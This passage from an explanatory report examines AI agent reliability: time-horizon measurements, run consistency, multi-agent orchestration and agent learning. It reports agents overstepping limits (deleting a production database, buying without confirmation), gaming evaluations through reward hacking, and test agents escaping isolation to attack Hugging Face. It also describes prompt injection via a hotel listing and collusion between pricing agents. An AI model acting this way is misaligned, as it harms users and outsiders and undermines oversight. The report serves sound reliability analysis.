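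A k of 0.6 would make the 80 percent horizon 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. This is closer to the newer models' ratios but doesn't explain Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09, since its estimated k was similar to the others'. Ord is puzzled by this and suspects there is too little data on any single model.

Horizons at high success rates are even more uncertain. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, but it implies a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. A company that needs 99 percent reliability can't get a usable figure from any of these curves and will have to test the agent on its own work.

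Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, disputes the conclusion that the hazard falls during a task. If easy tasks have a low constant hazard and hard tasks a higher one, an agent will complete many short tasks of both kinds, but almost all the long tasks it completes will be easy. A single curve fitted to all the results would then make the hazard appear to fall with length, even though it stays constant during each task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao proves that no curve of the kind METR fits, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises during a task.

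Repeated runs give more information about whether the hazard is constant. If it were, completing a one-hour task four times out of four would be as hard as completing a four-hour task once, so the horizon for four successes would be a quarter of the horizon for one. An analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Long tasks therefore seem to be harder for agents than repeated short ones, whereas a falling hazard would make them easier.

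Zhao's estimates show no clear sign of a falling hazard in any model. For the five strongest models on METR's original suite, the estimates are evidence against a falling hazard. On the newer suite, that evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR timed by watching people do them. The method also assumes that repeated runs don't fail for a shared reason, such as a fault in the testing software. Even if the result holds, it could mean either that mistakes build up during a task or that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Testing the same task at several lengths could distinguish between these explanations. For now, there is no good reason to think that an agent halfway through a long job is past the riskiest part.

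### The same task, five times

According to METR, an agent that completes half its tasks falls somewhere between always completing the same half and having an even chance on each one. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found that in 83 percent of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent.

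Consistent failure is easier to manage than unpredictable failure. If the agent always fails on trips with a stopover, the company can give those trips to a person. If it fails on one stopover in five for no apparent reason, somebody has to check every trip with a stopover.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in two sets, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general research problems that require web browsing and work with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

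Their measure of consistency is:

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed. A task counts 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three do. The measure rewards an agent for failing every time as much as for succeeding every time, so it has to be read alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can find more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability, which combines consistency with other measures, improved moderately over two years on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

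Agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently. For example, writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" might change the result. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on the GAIA benchmark they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent would need that ability to ask for help only on doubtful cases.

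These results come from two sets of tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only one agent program for each, so other programs might do better. The low consistency is compatible with METR's mostly unanimous runs, because METR's tasks range from a few seconds to many hours, and nearly every run will succeed at the shortest and fail at the longest. Inconsistency matters most for tasks near the limit of what an agent can do, and companies are likely to be interested in those tasks.

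Even a good test may not resemble the job an agent will do. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, checked 1,304 papers on agent tests for what a government office would need to know, including whether the tasks were realistic, what the agent cost to run and whether it treated groups fairly. No test met all their criteria. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, add that testing before deployment covers conditions at only one point in time, and those conditions will keep changing. For example, an agent that passed its tests on an airline's website may fail after the airline redesigns the site.

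### Vague goals and broad permissions

In all these tests, an agent fails when it doesn't complete the task, but it can also complete the task and do something unacceptable on the way. Suppose the Manchester traveller has a dentist's appointment on Monday afternoon that clashes with her flight to Vienna. An agent with access to her calendar might cancel the appointment to get her to Vienna on time, since nobody told it not to. A colleague would have asked first. She could forbid the agent to cancel appointments, but she can't list everything a sensible person would leave alone.

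Agents sometimes take actions that their instructions clearly forbid. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from Replit, a programming tools company, that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A production database holds the records a live service uses, so losing it can affect customers immediately. The underlying cause was that the assistant had the access needed to delete the database. As with payments, a software block would have been more dependable than an instruction to the model.

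In another reported case, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An approval prompt is similarly weak if the model itself has to recognise when one is needed.

Agents may often break rules under pressure. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report from November 2026, describes a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis that gave agents up to eight hours for realistic professional tasks. The best agent completed 12 percent of them. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, models broke at least one of the task's rules. The report is second-hand and doesn't explain how serious the violations were, and the number would mean little if most were trivial.

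### Reward hacking

An agent that works towards a measured result can sometimes get that result without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. Suppose the travel company scores its agent on whether each trip comes in under 900 euros. The agent could meet that target by booking a cheap room for the wrong night.

METR (2026) met this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating. METR adds that a test's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model.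 OpenAI provided access to the model and had to approve the text before METR published it, which makes an unflattering finding somewhat more credible.

An agent that cheats on a test can harm outsiders if it can reach their systems. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

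The incident had at least two causes. The agents sought information about their score instead of only doing the task, and the barriers meant to confine them failed. With better barriers, the same behaviour would have spoiled a test but harmed nobody outside OpenAI. How so many agents came to act together is a separate problem in the design of multi-agent systems.

OpenAI did not stop the attack while it was going on. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press accounts, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI later reported that its researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, growing faster after its response to the incident.

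These agents were being tested partly on breaking into systems, so the incident is little evidence of how often an agent that books travel would attack a hotel's computer systems. It does show that agents can cause serious harm without anyone intending it, and that the company running them may be slow to notice.

### Prompt injection

An agent can also do harm on behalf of someone other than its user. In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent will follow them. For example, a dishonest hotel owner might add a line to the hotel's description telling AI assistants to book its most expensive room. A traveller who relies on the agent to read the description won't see that line.

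This works because the agent's history is text that contains both the traveller's request and everything the agent has read since. The model has to judge from the content which parts are instructions from the traveller and which are information about hotels. People make similar judgements when they read a fraudulent email, but an agent may read hundreds of pages during one task, and an attacker can try the same text on every agent that visits.

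The damage depends on what the system can do. A recommendation engine that reads the hotel's description might rank the hotel too high. A copilot might recommend the expensive room in its draft, where the traveller could notice the price. An agent with her company's card could pay for the room, and one that can also read her email could forward her private messages to the attacker. Overly broad permissions therefore make a prompt injection more dangerous, even though the attacker has no access to her accounts.

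Rabanser and colleagues measured how reliable agents are when tools break or people phrase a request differently, but they did not test deliberate attacks. An attacker will look for cases where an agent fails and repeat them, so a low failure rate in ordinary use is no evidence of a low failure rate under attack.

### Effects before anyone reads the output

A copilot may also misread a vague request or repeat a line from a malicious web page, but a person can still catch the mistake in its draft. Similarly, a traveller can ignore a bad flight that a recommendation engine ranks first. An agent, however, may complete an action before anyone knows about it. Rystrøm and colleagues quote a description of agents as able to "take multiple consequential actions in rapid succession" before a human notices.

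The formula for the value of a copilot's suggestion shows what this costs. An agent without approval prompts is equivalent to a copilot whose user accepts everything unread, so she spends no time on reading but also catches no mistakes. The expected gain from each action is then:

gain = p·s − (1 − p)·L

where p is the chance that the action is right, s is the time it saves and L is the time lost if it is wrong. If a right action saves a minute and a wrong one costs five, the agent saves time only if more than 83 percent of its actions are right. If a wrong one costs an hour, it needs more than 98 percent. The calculation also leaves out later steps that build on the mistake. Once the agent has booked a flight for the wrong week, it will go on to book a hotel to match.

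Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, because people review its work, but would be unacceptable working unsupervised. They think this helps explain why coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable. It also means a company can't judge an agent by the record of the copilot it replaces, even if both use the same model, because the copilot's users were correcting some of its mistakes.

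### Are most agent actions harmless?

One reasonable objection is that most agent actions carry little risk and are easy to undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Rabanser and colleagues also found that rule violations on the airline tasks were usually of low or moderate severity. The newest models broke the fewest rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a company can normally correct.

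The reply is correct about typical actions and is a good argument against making people approve every search. But an average over all agents may not apply to a particular one. Suppose a company's agent books 10,000 trips a year, takes ten actions for each, and gets 1 percent of its irreversible actions wrong. If 0.8 percent of its actions were irreversible, which is Anthropic's average, that would be 800 of 100,000 actions, and eight of them would be mistakes. If two in ten were irreversible, as in the Vienna trip, the agent would make 200 irreversible mistakes a year.

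The company might accept even that. If half of the mistakes were wasted tickets at 560 euros each, they would cost 56,000 euros, less than 1 percent of the cost of 10,000 trips at 850 euros each. A hospital could not accept 100 wrongly deleted patient records in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have a good average.

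Someone also has to notice a mistake while there is still time to undo it. The traveller can cancel her hotel for free until Sunday, but that doesn't help if she first looks at the booking on Monday. A deleted file is recoverable only if there is a backup, and an agent with broad enough permissions could delete the backup too.

Actions that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Reading a confidential contract changes nothing, and an agent can delete a short note it has posted on a public page. But if the note quotes the contract, a competitor may read it before the agent deletes it.

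## How several agents are made to work together

A developer could divide the planning of the Vienna trip among three agents: one to find flights, one to find hotels and one to check the plan against the company's expense policy. Orchestration is the set of rules by which agents divide work and combine their results. An extra agent may catch a mistake that another missed, but agents can also misunderstand one another, do the same work twice and use up their budget on messages.

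### Why developers divide the work

The simplest reason to use several agents is speed, because they can search at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that uses several Claude agents to research one question. Running the agents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 percent.

Each agent also has its own history. The hotel agent can read 200 reviews and pass on three sentences, so the reviews don't take up space that the flight agent needs for fares. But the other agents don't receive the details that the hotel agent leaves out, such as building work next door to the hotel.

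A developer can also give each agent different tools and permissions. Only one of the three needs the company's card. If the hotel agent can't pay, a prompt injection on a hotel's website can't make it buy anything, although the injected instruction might still reach the agent that can pay through the hotel agent's summary.

Different tools don't always require different agents. According to *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent that chooses from a library of skills can perform almost as well as several agents. It also uses far fewer tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, which developers usually pay for. But its choices get worse once the library passes a certain size, especially if the skills are similar.

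The last reason is that an agent may be better at finding mistakes in a plan it didn't write, because its history doesn't contain the reasoning that led to them.

### Four arrangements

Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT, whose equations describe the decision loop, compare four ways of organising several agents. All four could handle the Vienna trip after the direct flight sells out.

Independent agents have no contact with each other, and software merges their answers. The flight agent picks the 560-euro flight via Frankfurt, the hotel agent picks the 360-euro room beside the office, and the policy agent reports that the limit is 900 euros. The software puts all three answers into one document, and the traveller receives a 920-euro plan, which is over the limit. In Kim and colleagues' version, the merging step doesn't compare the answers or take a vote.

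A central orchestrator is an agent that assigns the work and receives all the results. It requests fares from the flight agent, gives the arrival time to the hotel agent and sends both choices to the policy agent. When the policy agent rejects the total, the orchestrator requests a room under 340 euros from the hotel agent. The orchestrator can detect conflicting results, but if it records the wrong week, the other agents will all search that week.

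Peers exchange proposals in rounds until they agree. The flight agent proposes the Frankfurt flight, the policy agent objects to the total cost, and the hotel agent offers a cheaper room. No single agent can misdirect the others, but they can persuade each other to abandon a right answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that criticised each other's probability estimates until a correct minority view disappeared.

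A hybrid has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents send some messages directly to each other. The flight agent could tell the hotel agent that the traveller lands at 18:20, and the orchestrator would still approve the final plan.

### Results from 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues first published their comparison in December 2025 and have since revised it. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, an arrangement of agents and a benchmark (a standard set of tasks). The tests covered six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements, including a single agent. They gave every configuration the same tools and prompts and matched the computing budgets, which averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

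| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with independent agents | Change with a central orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Step-by-step planning (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

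Compared with a single agent, a team led by an orchestrator raised the success rate on financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent, while independent agents lowered it on PlanCraft from 56.8 to 17.0 percent. Peer agents did best on web searches (+9.2 percent) and office tasks (+5.6 percent). Across all benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change relative to the single agent was −0.3 percent.

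Financial analysis suits a team of agents because its parts don't depend much on each other. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before, so little of the work can be divided. The teams assigned one agent to look up a recipe, which takes a single search, and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

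For the Vienna trip, two agents can search for flights and hotels at the same time, but the flight and hotel must fit the same dates and budget. It would probably be best to split the searching between them and leave the choosing and booking to one agent.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Turns per task | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
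| Independent agents | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Peers | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Central orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

With a limit of 4,800 tokens, a single agent has about 670 tokens for each turn, or round of reasoning and response, while a hybrid team has about 110. This helps explain why a team can do worse than one of its members working alone.

The last column, trace-level error amplification, gives an estimate from run records of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Independent agents failed 63.0 percent of tasks, compared with 53.4 percent for a single agent. That is 1.18 times as many failures, not the 17.2 times that the amplification figure might suggest. An orchestrator can stop some mistakes before they reach the final answer, which fits its lower figure of 4.4. But amplification did not significantly predict success once Kim and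 colleagues accounted for efficiency and the other measures.

### The 45 percent rule

Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb, which is that extra agents bring little benefit once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45 percent of the tasks. The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In that formula, the effect of adding agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate, in standardised units)

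This is zero at 0.17 standardised units, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 percent.

The threshold is much less certain than it appears when given as a single number. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the −0.236 is no longer significant after correcting for the 260 results coming from only six benchmarks. The link between higher single-agent scores and higher system scores does remain significant, but it doesn't mean that extra agents stop helping. Kim and colleagues checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, each with only 20 tasks. In 15 of the combinations, it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent.

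In cross-validation, the full formula explains about 37 percent of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it (R² = 0.373). A much simpler formula, which uses only the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains about 36 percent (R² = 0.360). The coordination measures therefore add little to predictions of how often a system will succeed.

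The formula is better at ranking the arrangements, which is mostly what a company needs when choosing one. It picked the best of the five in 87 percent of the held-back cases, compared with 54 percent for a formula based only on the model's ability and 20 percent for guessing. But the held-back cases came from the same six benchmarks, and none of those involved booking travel for a traveler whose plans might change.

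### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic reports a much larger benefit from its own team of agents. A lead agent reads the question, makes a plan and saves it to memory, because the software cuts the agent's history if it exceeds 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then creates subagents and gives each a part of the question. They search in parallel and return their findings, and the lead agent decides whether to create more subagents. Finally, a separate agent matches the answer's claims to their sources.

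On Anthropic's internal test, a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2 percent higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the work, but the single agent, which ran its searches one at a time, failed.

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Anthropic did not keep the computing budget equal. Its single agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens for the task. On one public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Anthropic also sells tokens and did not publish the internal test, so the 90.2 percent is weaker evidence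 than it looks. Still, a customer who needs the list of board members may be willing to pay four times as much for a correct answer.

Early versions of Anthropic's system wasted a lot of effort. Some lead agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. When one lead agent passed on only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also set rules for team size. Finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research might use more than ten subagents.

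Anthropic put its stronger model in the lead, but Kim and colleagues found that, for web searches, teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. This makes some sense if searching is harder than dividing up the work. Anthropic also warns that teams are a poor fit for work in which agents depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most programming.

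### Teamwork compared with repeated attempts

A team of agents gets several attempts at a problem, so comparing it with one answer from one model gives it an advantage unrelated to teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, illustrates this with results from Choi and colleagues on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. A single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time, and five agents that debated their answers were right 71.5 percent of the time. But a majority vote among five answers, without debate, was right 74.7 percent of the time.

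The same thing happened in many of the other results that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited from nine studies. A team beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts. Against single-agent methods with several attempts or a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

Debate is expensive because the agents have to read each other's messages. If K agents debate for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the number of separate answers that would use the same number of tokens is:

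k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model generates rather than receives as input. With five agents, two rounds and an r of one half, k is 20, so a fair comparison is between the five agents and a vote among 20 answers.

Debate can also make good agents worse. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent has a 30 percent chance of switching to the right answer, and a right agent has a 10 percent chance of switching to a wrong one. If 60 percent of the agents start out right, 66 percent will be right after a round. If 90 percent start out right, only 84 percent will be, because there are many more right agents to mislead. The break-even point is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 percent. This simplified model assumes that the chance of switching doesn't depend on how many other agents disagree, but it offers one reason why strong models might gain less from teamwork.

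Messages are more useful when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if all the agents have the same evidence, exchanging messages cannot add information about the answer, although it may help them reason about that evidence. In the Vienna case, the flight agent knows the fare, the hotel agent knows the room price and the policy agent knows the limit, so none can tell on its own whether the trip is within budget. Even then, the agents have to share the right facts and interpret them correctly. In an experiment that divided the evidence among copies of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

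### A test with customers

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 percent rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their team of agents resembled the one for the Vienna trip. An orchestrator talked to the customer, another agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy. For each combination of model and company, Yang and Shi compared the team with a single agent built on the same model, and they limited the number of tokens the team could write.

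In about 7,950 conversations, the team never outperformed the single agent under the main test conditions. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed basic checks and tied in the other. In the main analysis, its success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95 percent confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two combinations where the 45 percent rule predicted a benefit, its success rate was 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the single agent's typical number of tokens. The policy adviser was included mainly to reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it did not measurably do so.

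Part of this gap may come from how Yang and Shi built the team. The orchestrator planned without seeing the tool descriptions, which only the database agent had. About three quarters of the orchestrator's orders to change the database did not go through exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not repeat the full test with it. When they changed the model that played the customer, the team gained 10 points in one combination near the 45 percent threshold.

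The test is therefore weak evidence about well-built teams, but good evidence that a sensible-looking team can do much worse than one agent. A travel company would be wise to start with a single agent and add others only if the team does better at the same cost.

### What a checker is worth

Checking is the most plausible reason to add an agent, and how much it helps depends on the checker. Suppose a trip has four subtasks (flight, hotel, expense check and calendar), each with a 5 percent chance of error, and all four must be right. The trip then goes wrong 18.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). If a checker catches and repairs three in four errors, the error rate per subtask falls to 1.25 percent, and the trip goes wrong 4.9 percent of the time (1 − 0.9875⁴).

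This assumes that the checker never spoils anything. If it changes a share f of the right results to wrong ones, the error rate for each subtask is:

q = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e is the original error rate and c is the share of errors the checker repairs.

| Checker | Trips that go wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 18.5% |
| Repairs three errors in four | 4.9% |
| Repairs three in four, but misses all of the half that stem from a misreading it shares | 11.9% |
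| Repairs three in four, but spoils 2 percent of right results | 12.0% |

If the checker changes more than about 4 percent of correct results into wrong ones, the trip is safer without it. Two agents built on the same model are also likely to share some misreadings, such as reading 3/11 as 11 March when it means 3 November.

Kim and colleagues found that having agents check each other's work reduced factual errors by 22.7 percent on average, far less than the 75 percent in the example. A bad check can also be worse than none if people trust it. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which examines agents that investigate faults, found that verification failures strongly predicted that an agent would fail at its task.

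### How teams fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known list of these failures. It sorts 14 kinds into three groups, which are easy to picture in the trip example.

- System design issues include disobeying the task, as when the hotel agent ignores the 340-euro limit.
- Inter-agent misalignment includes withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. The hotel agent might know that reception closes at six and not mention it to the flight agent.
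- Task verification failures include stopping too early and approving a wrong result, such as a plan with the hotel booked for the wrong night.

The published version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* bases these categories on 150 records of runs, which experts read closely. Their agreement was high, at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. A language model then helped to label the 1,642 records, from seven systems, in the *MAD* dataset. The dataset also includes a file of 19 records that three people labelled to measure agreement. Most of the labels therefore depend on a model's judgement, and the runs used older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so the list is more useful for deciding where to look for failures than for estimating how often each one happens today.

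A single agent can also disobey instructions or stop too early, but misalignment between agents arises only when they work together. It often begins with an unchecked assumption. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that solved puzzles together. In 109 descriptions, agents moved without confirming the layout of a cube puzzle, and in 34 they gave incorrect availability times in a seating task. For the trip, a simple precaution would be to make the hotel agent repeat the dates and the price limit before it reserves anything.

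### Agents with different owners

So far, all the agents have worked for the traveller. A hotel may have its own agent that answers questions, makes offers and tries to sell her a better room. No orchestrator has authority over both sides, and neither side can read the other's instructions.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the dangers into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but fail to reach it. The traveller's agent and the hotel's agent may both want a booking for 3 November, for example, but the hotel's agent reads 3/11 as 11 March. In a conflict, the agents want different things, as when the hotel's agent tries to raise the price by claiming that only one room is left. In collusion, agents co-operate at somebody else's expense. The pricing agents of several Vienna hotels might each find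 that they earn more by not undercutting the others, and every traveller would pay more.

These dangers need different remedies. A shared date format would prevent the misread booking but would not stop an agent from lying. Collusion is the hardest to notice because the agents work together smoothly and every booking succeeds. To detect it, an inspector would have to compare prices across many hotels, much as she would examine a recommendation engine's effects across many users.

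*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built to study such dealings. Customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only under ideal search conditions, and results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times as much from speed as from quality.

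The customers were simulated and the models are about a year old, so the size of the effect may have changed. If it persists, hotels will compete to answer first instead of making better offers. The traveller's software could prevent this by waiting a minute, collecting all the offers and showing them to the model in random order. People also tend to favour whatever is at the top of a page, but an agent that always takes the first offer could make the same mistake for thousands of customers.

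### Tracing a mistake through several agents

Suppose the traveller asks to be home by Wednesday night. The orchestrator tells the flight agent to find a return flight on Wednesday, and the flight agent picks one that leaves Vienna at 22:30 and lands in Manchester after midnight. The policy agent approves it because the fare is within the limit. Both agents followed their instructions, but the traveller gets home on Thursday because the orchestrator passed on the day of travel and left out the deadline for getting home.

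With one agent, an inspector could read a single history from the request to the booking. With several, she has to compare their histories and notice, without any alert, that "home by" became "return on" in a message between two agents. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that failed runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any error signal.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) reviews methods for identifying which agent and which step caused a failure. One method, counterfactual replay, changes a step in the record and reruns the rest to see whether the result improves. In the Vienna case, one replay would prove little, because the agents may act differently on a second run for unrelated reasons. It would also be hard to single out one cause, because at least two changes would have prevented the late arrival: a more exact message from the orchestrator, or a policy agent that checked times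 as well as fares. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a single failure to have several labels.

Judges, whether models or people, also disagree about what causes failures. In *MAESTRO*, language models could give different explanations for the same failures. In *The Collaboration Tax*, experts judged whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other, and their agreement was only about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

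A developer can make tracing easier by attaching the traveller's original words to every message and recording who sent it, who received it and what they did next. Anthropic couldn't tell why its agents missed obvious information until it recorded their full runs. It also monitors the pattern of interactions between agents without reading users' conversations. But a record of planned messages may not include unplanned contact, like that among OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents during the attack on Hugging Face.

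Checking each agent separately isn't enough either. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that interactions between components can cause accidents even when each component works as designed. In the Vienna case, somebody has to compare the final booking with what the traveller asked for.

If the hotel's agent is also involved, neither side has the full record. The traveller's employer has the messages its agents sent and received, but only the hotel can see why its agent offered that room at that price. Each side can show that its agents followed their instructions, but this does not settle who should pay for the mistake.

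## How agents learn from results

If the traveller gets home from Vienna on Thursday instead of Wednesday, her employer will want the agents to avoid the same mistake next time. Whether they can depends on what changes in the system after a trip. Developers use "learning" for at least four different changes, and an agent advertised as learning continuously may make only one of them.

### Four things called learning

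Within a task, an agent adjusts because each result is added to its history, as happened when the direct flight to Vienna sold out. That history doesn't carry over to the next trip unless the software saves it.

An agent with memory saves part of what happens during a task. After a user's trip to Vienna, it might store a note that the direct Monday flight often sells out, and read that note when somebody else asks to go there.

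Developers or the agent itself can also rewrite the agent's prompts (standing instructions it reads at the start of each task), skills (reusable procedures) and tools. For example, the agent could write a small program that converts all dates to one format and use it on every later trip. Rewriting prompts overlaps with using memory, because agent software often pastes stored notes into the prompt.

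Finally, the developer can update the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it writes. Training changes many of them slightly, so no single number corresponds to a lesson such as "avoid midnight arrivals".

| | What does the system store? | How fast does it change? | Who can inspect it? | How can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting within a task | The history of actions and observations | After every step | Anyone with the record of the run | Start again with an empty history |
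| Memory | Notes, facts and records of past tasks | After each task, or during it | Anyone with access to the store, since the entries are usually plain text | Delete or correct an entry, or restore an earlier copy |
| Prompts, skills and tools | Instructions, procedures and code | Within minutes if the agent edits them, more slowly if people do | Anyone who can open the files and understand the code | Restore the earlier files |
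| Weights | Billions of numbers | Usually every few months, with a new release; within hours in a few products | Mainly the developer, by testing how the model behaves | Load an earlier saved version |

### Weights mostly stay fixed between releases

According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), today's agents use models whose weights developers fix at deployment and seldom update afterwards. Training is expensive, a model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, and every update needs new evaluations and safety checks. Another obstacle, according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), is that the company training a model usually can't access the systems in which its customers use it.

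*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) comes closest to counting how many agents learn by updating their models' weights. It examined 20 deployed agents in detail. Fourteen used off-the-shelf models with no further training, five used models that the team had trained on examples, at least for some customers, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. So at most six of the 20 could have been updating their weights in use, and the figures don't show whether any of them were. The sample is small, and practice may have changed since 2025.

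For most agents, "continuous learning" probably means memory, perhaps with edited prompts. One exception is Cursor, the maker of the AI code editor, which trains models on live use. Another is *CLaaS* (2026), a research system that collects records of an agent's work, uses them to update the model's weights, and loads the new weights into the running server.

Use can also change the weights of later models, more slowly and without anyone planning it. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) points out that GPT-3.5's training data included text that people had generated with GPT-3 and chosen to share online. The paper proves that repeatedly training on outputs that users chose to keep is a special case of reinforcement learning. The reward is whatever made people keep an output, and the developer has little control over it. As records of agents' work enter training data,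 the same process could affect how later models act.

Recommendation engines often learn faster than agents do, because their developers can retrain them regularly on clicks. But what a conventional engine learns only affects how it ranks items. Lin and colleagues list a much wider range of actions for agents inside recommendation systems, including asking questions, browsing the web and, where the developer allows it, reserving and scheduling. An agent that learns a bad lesson can therefore buy a poor flight, while a conventional engine can only rank it first. This makes how often a system learns a poor measure of how much oversight it needs.

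### Written lessons from past attempts

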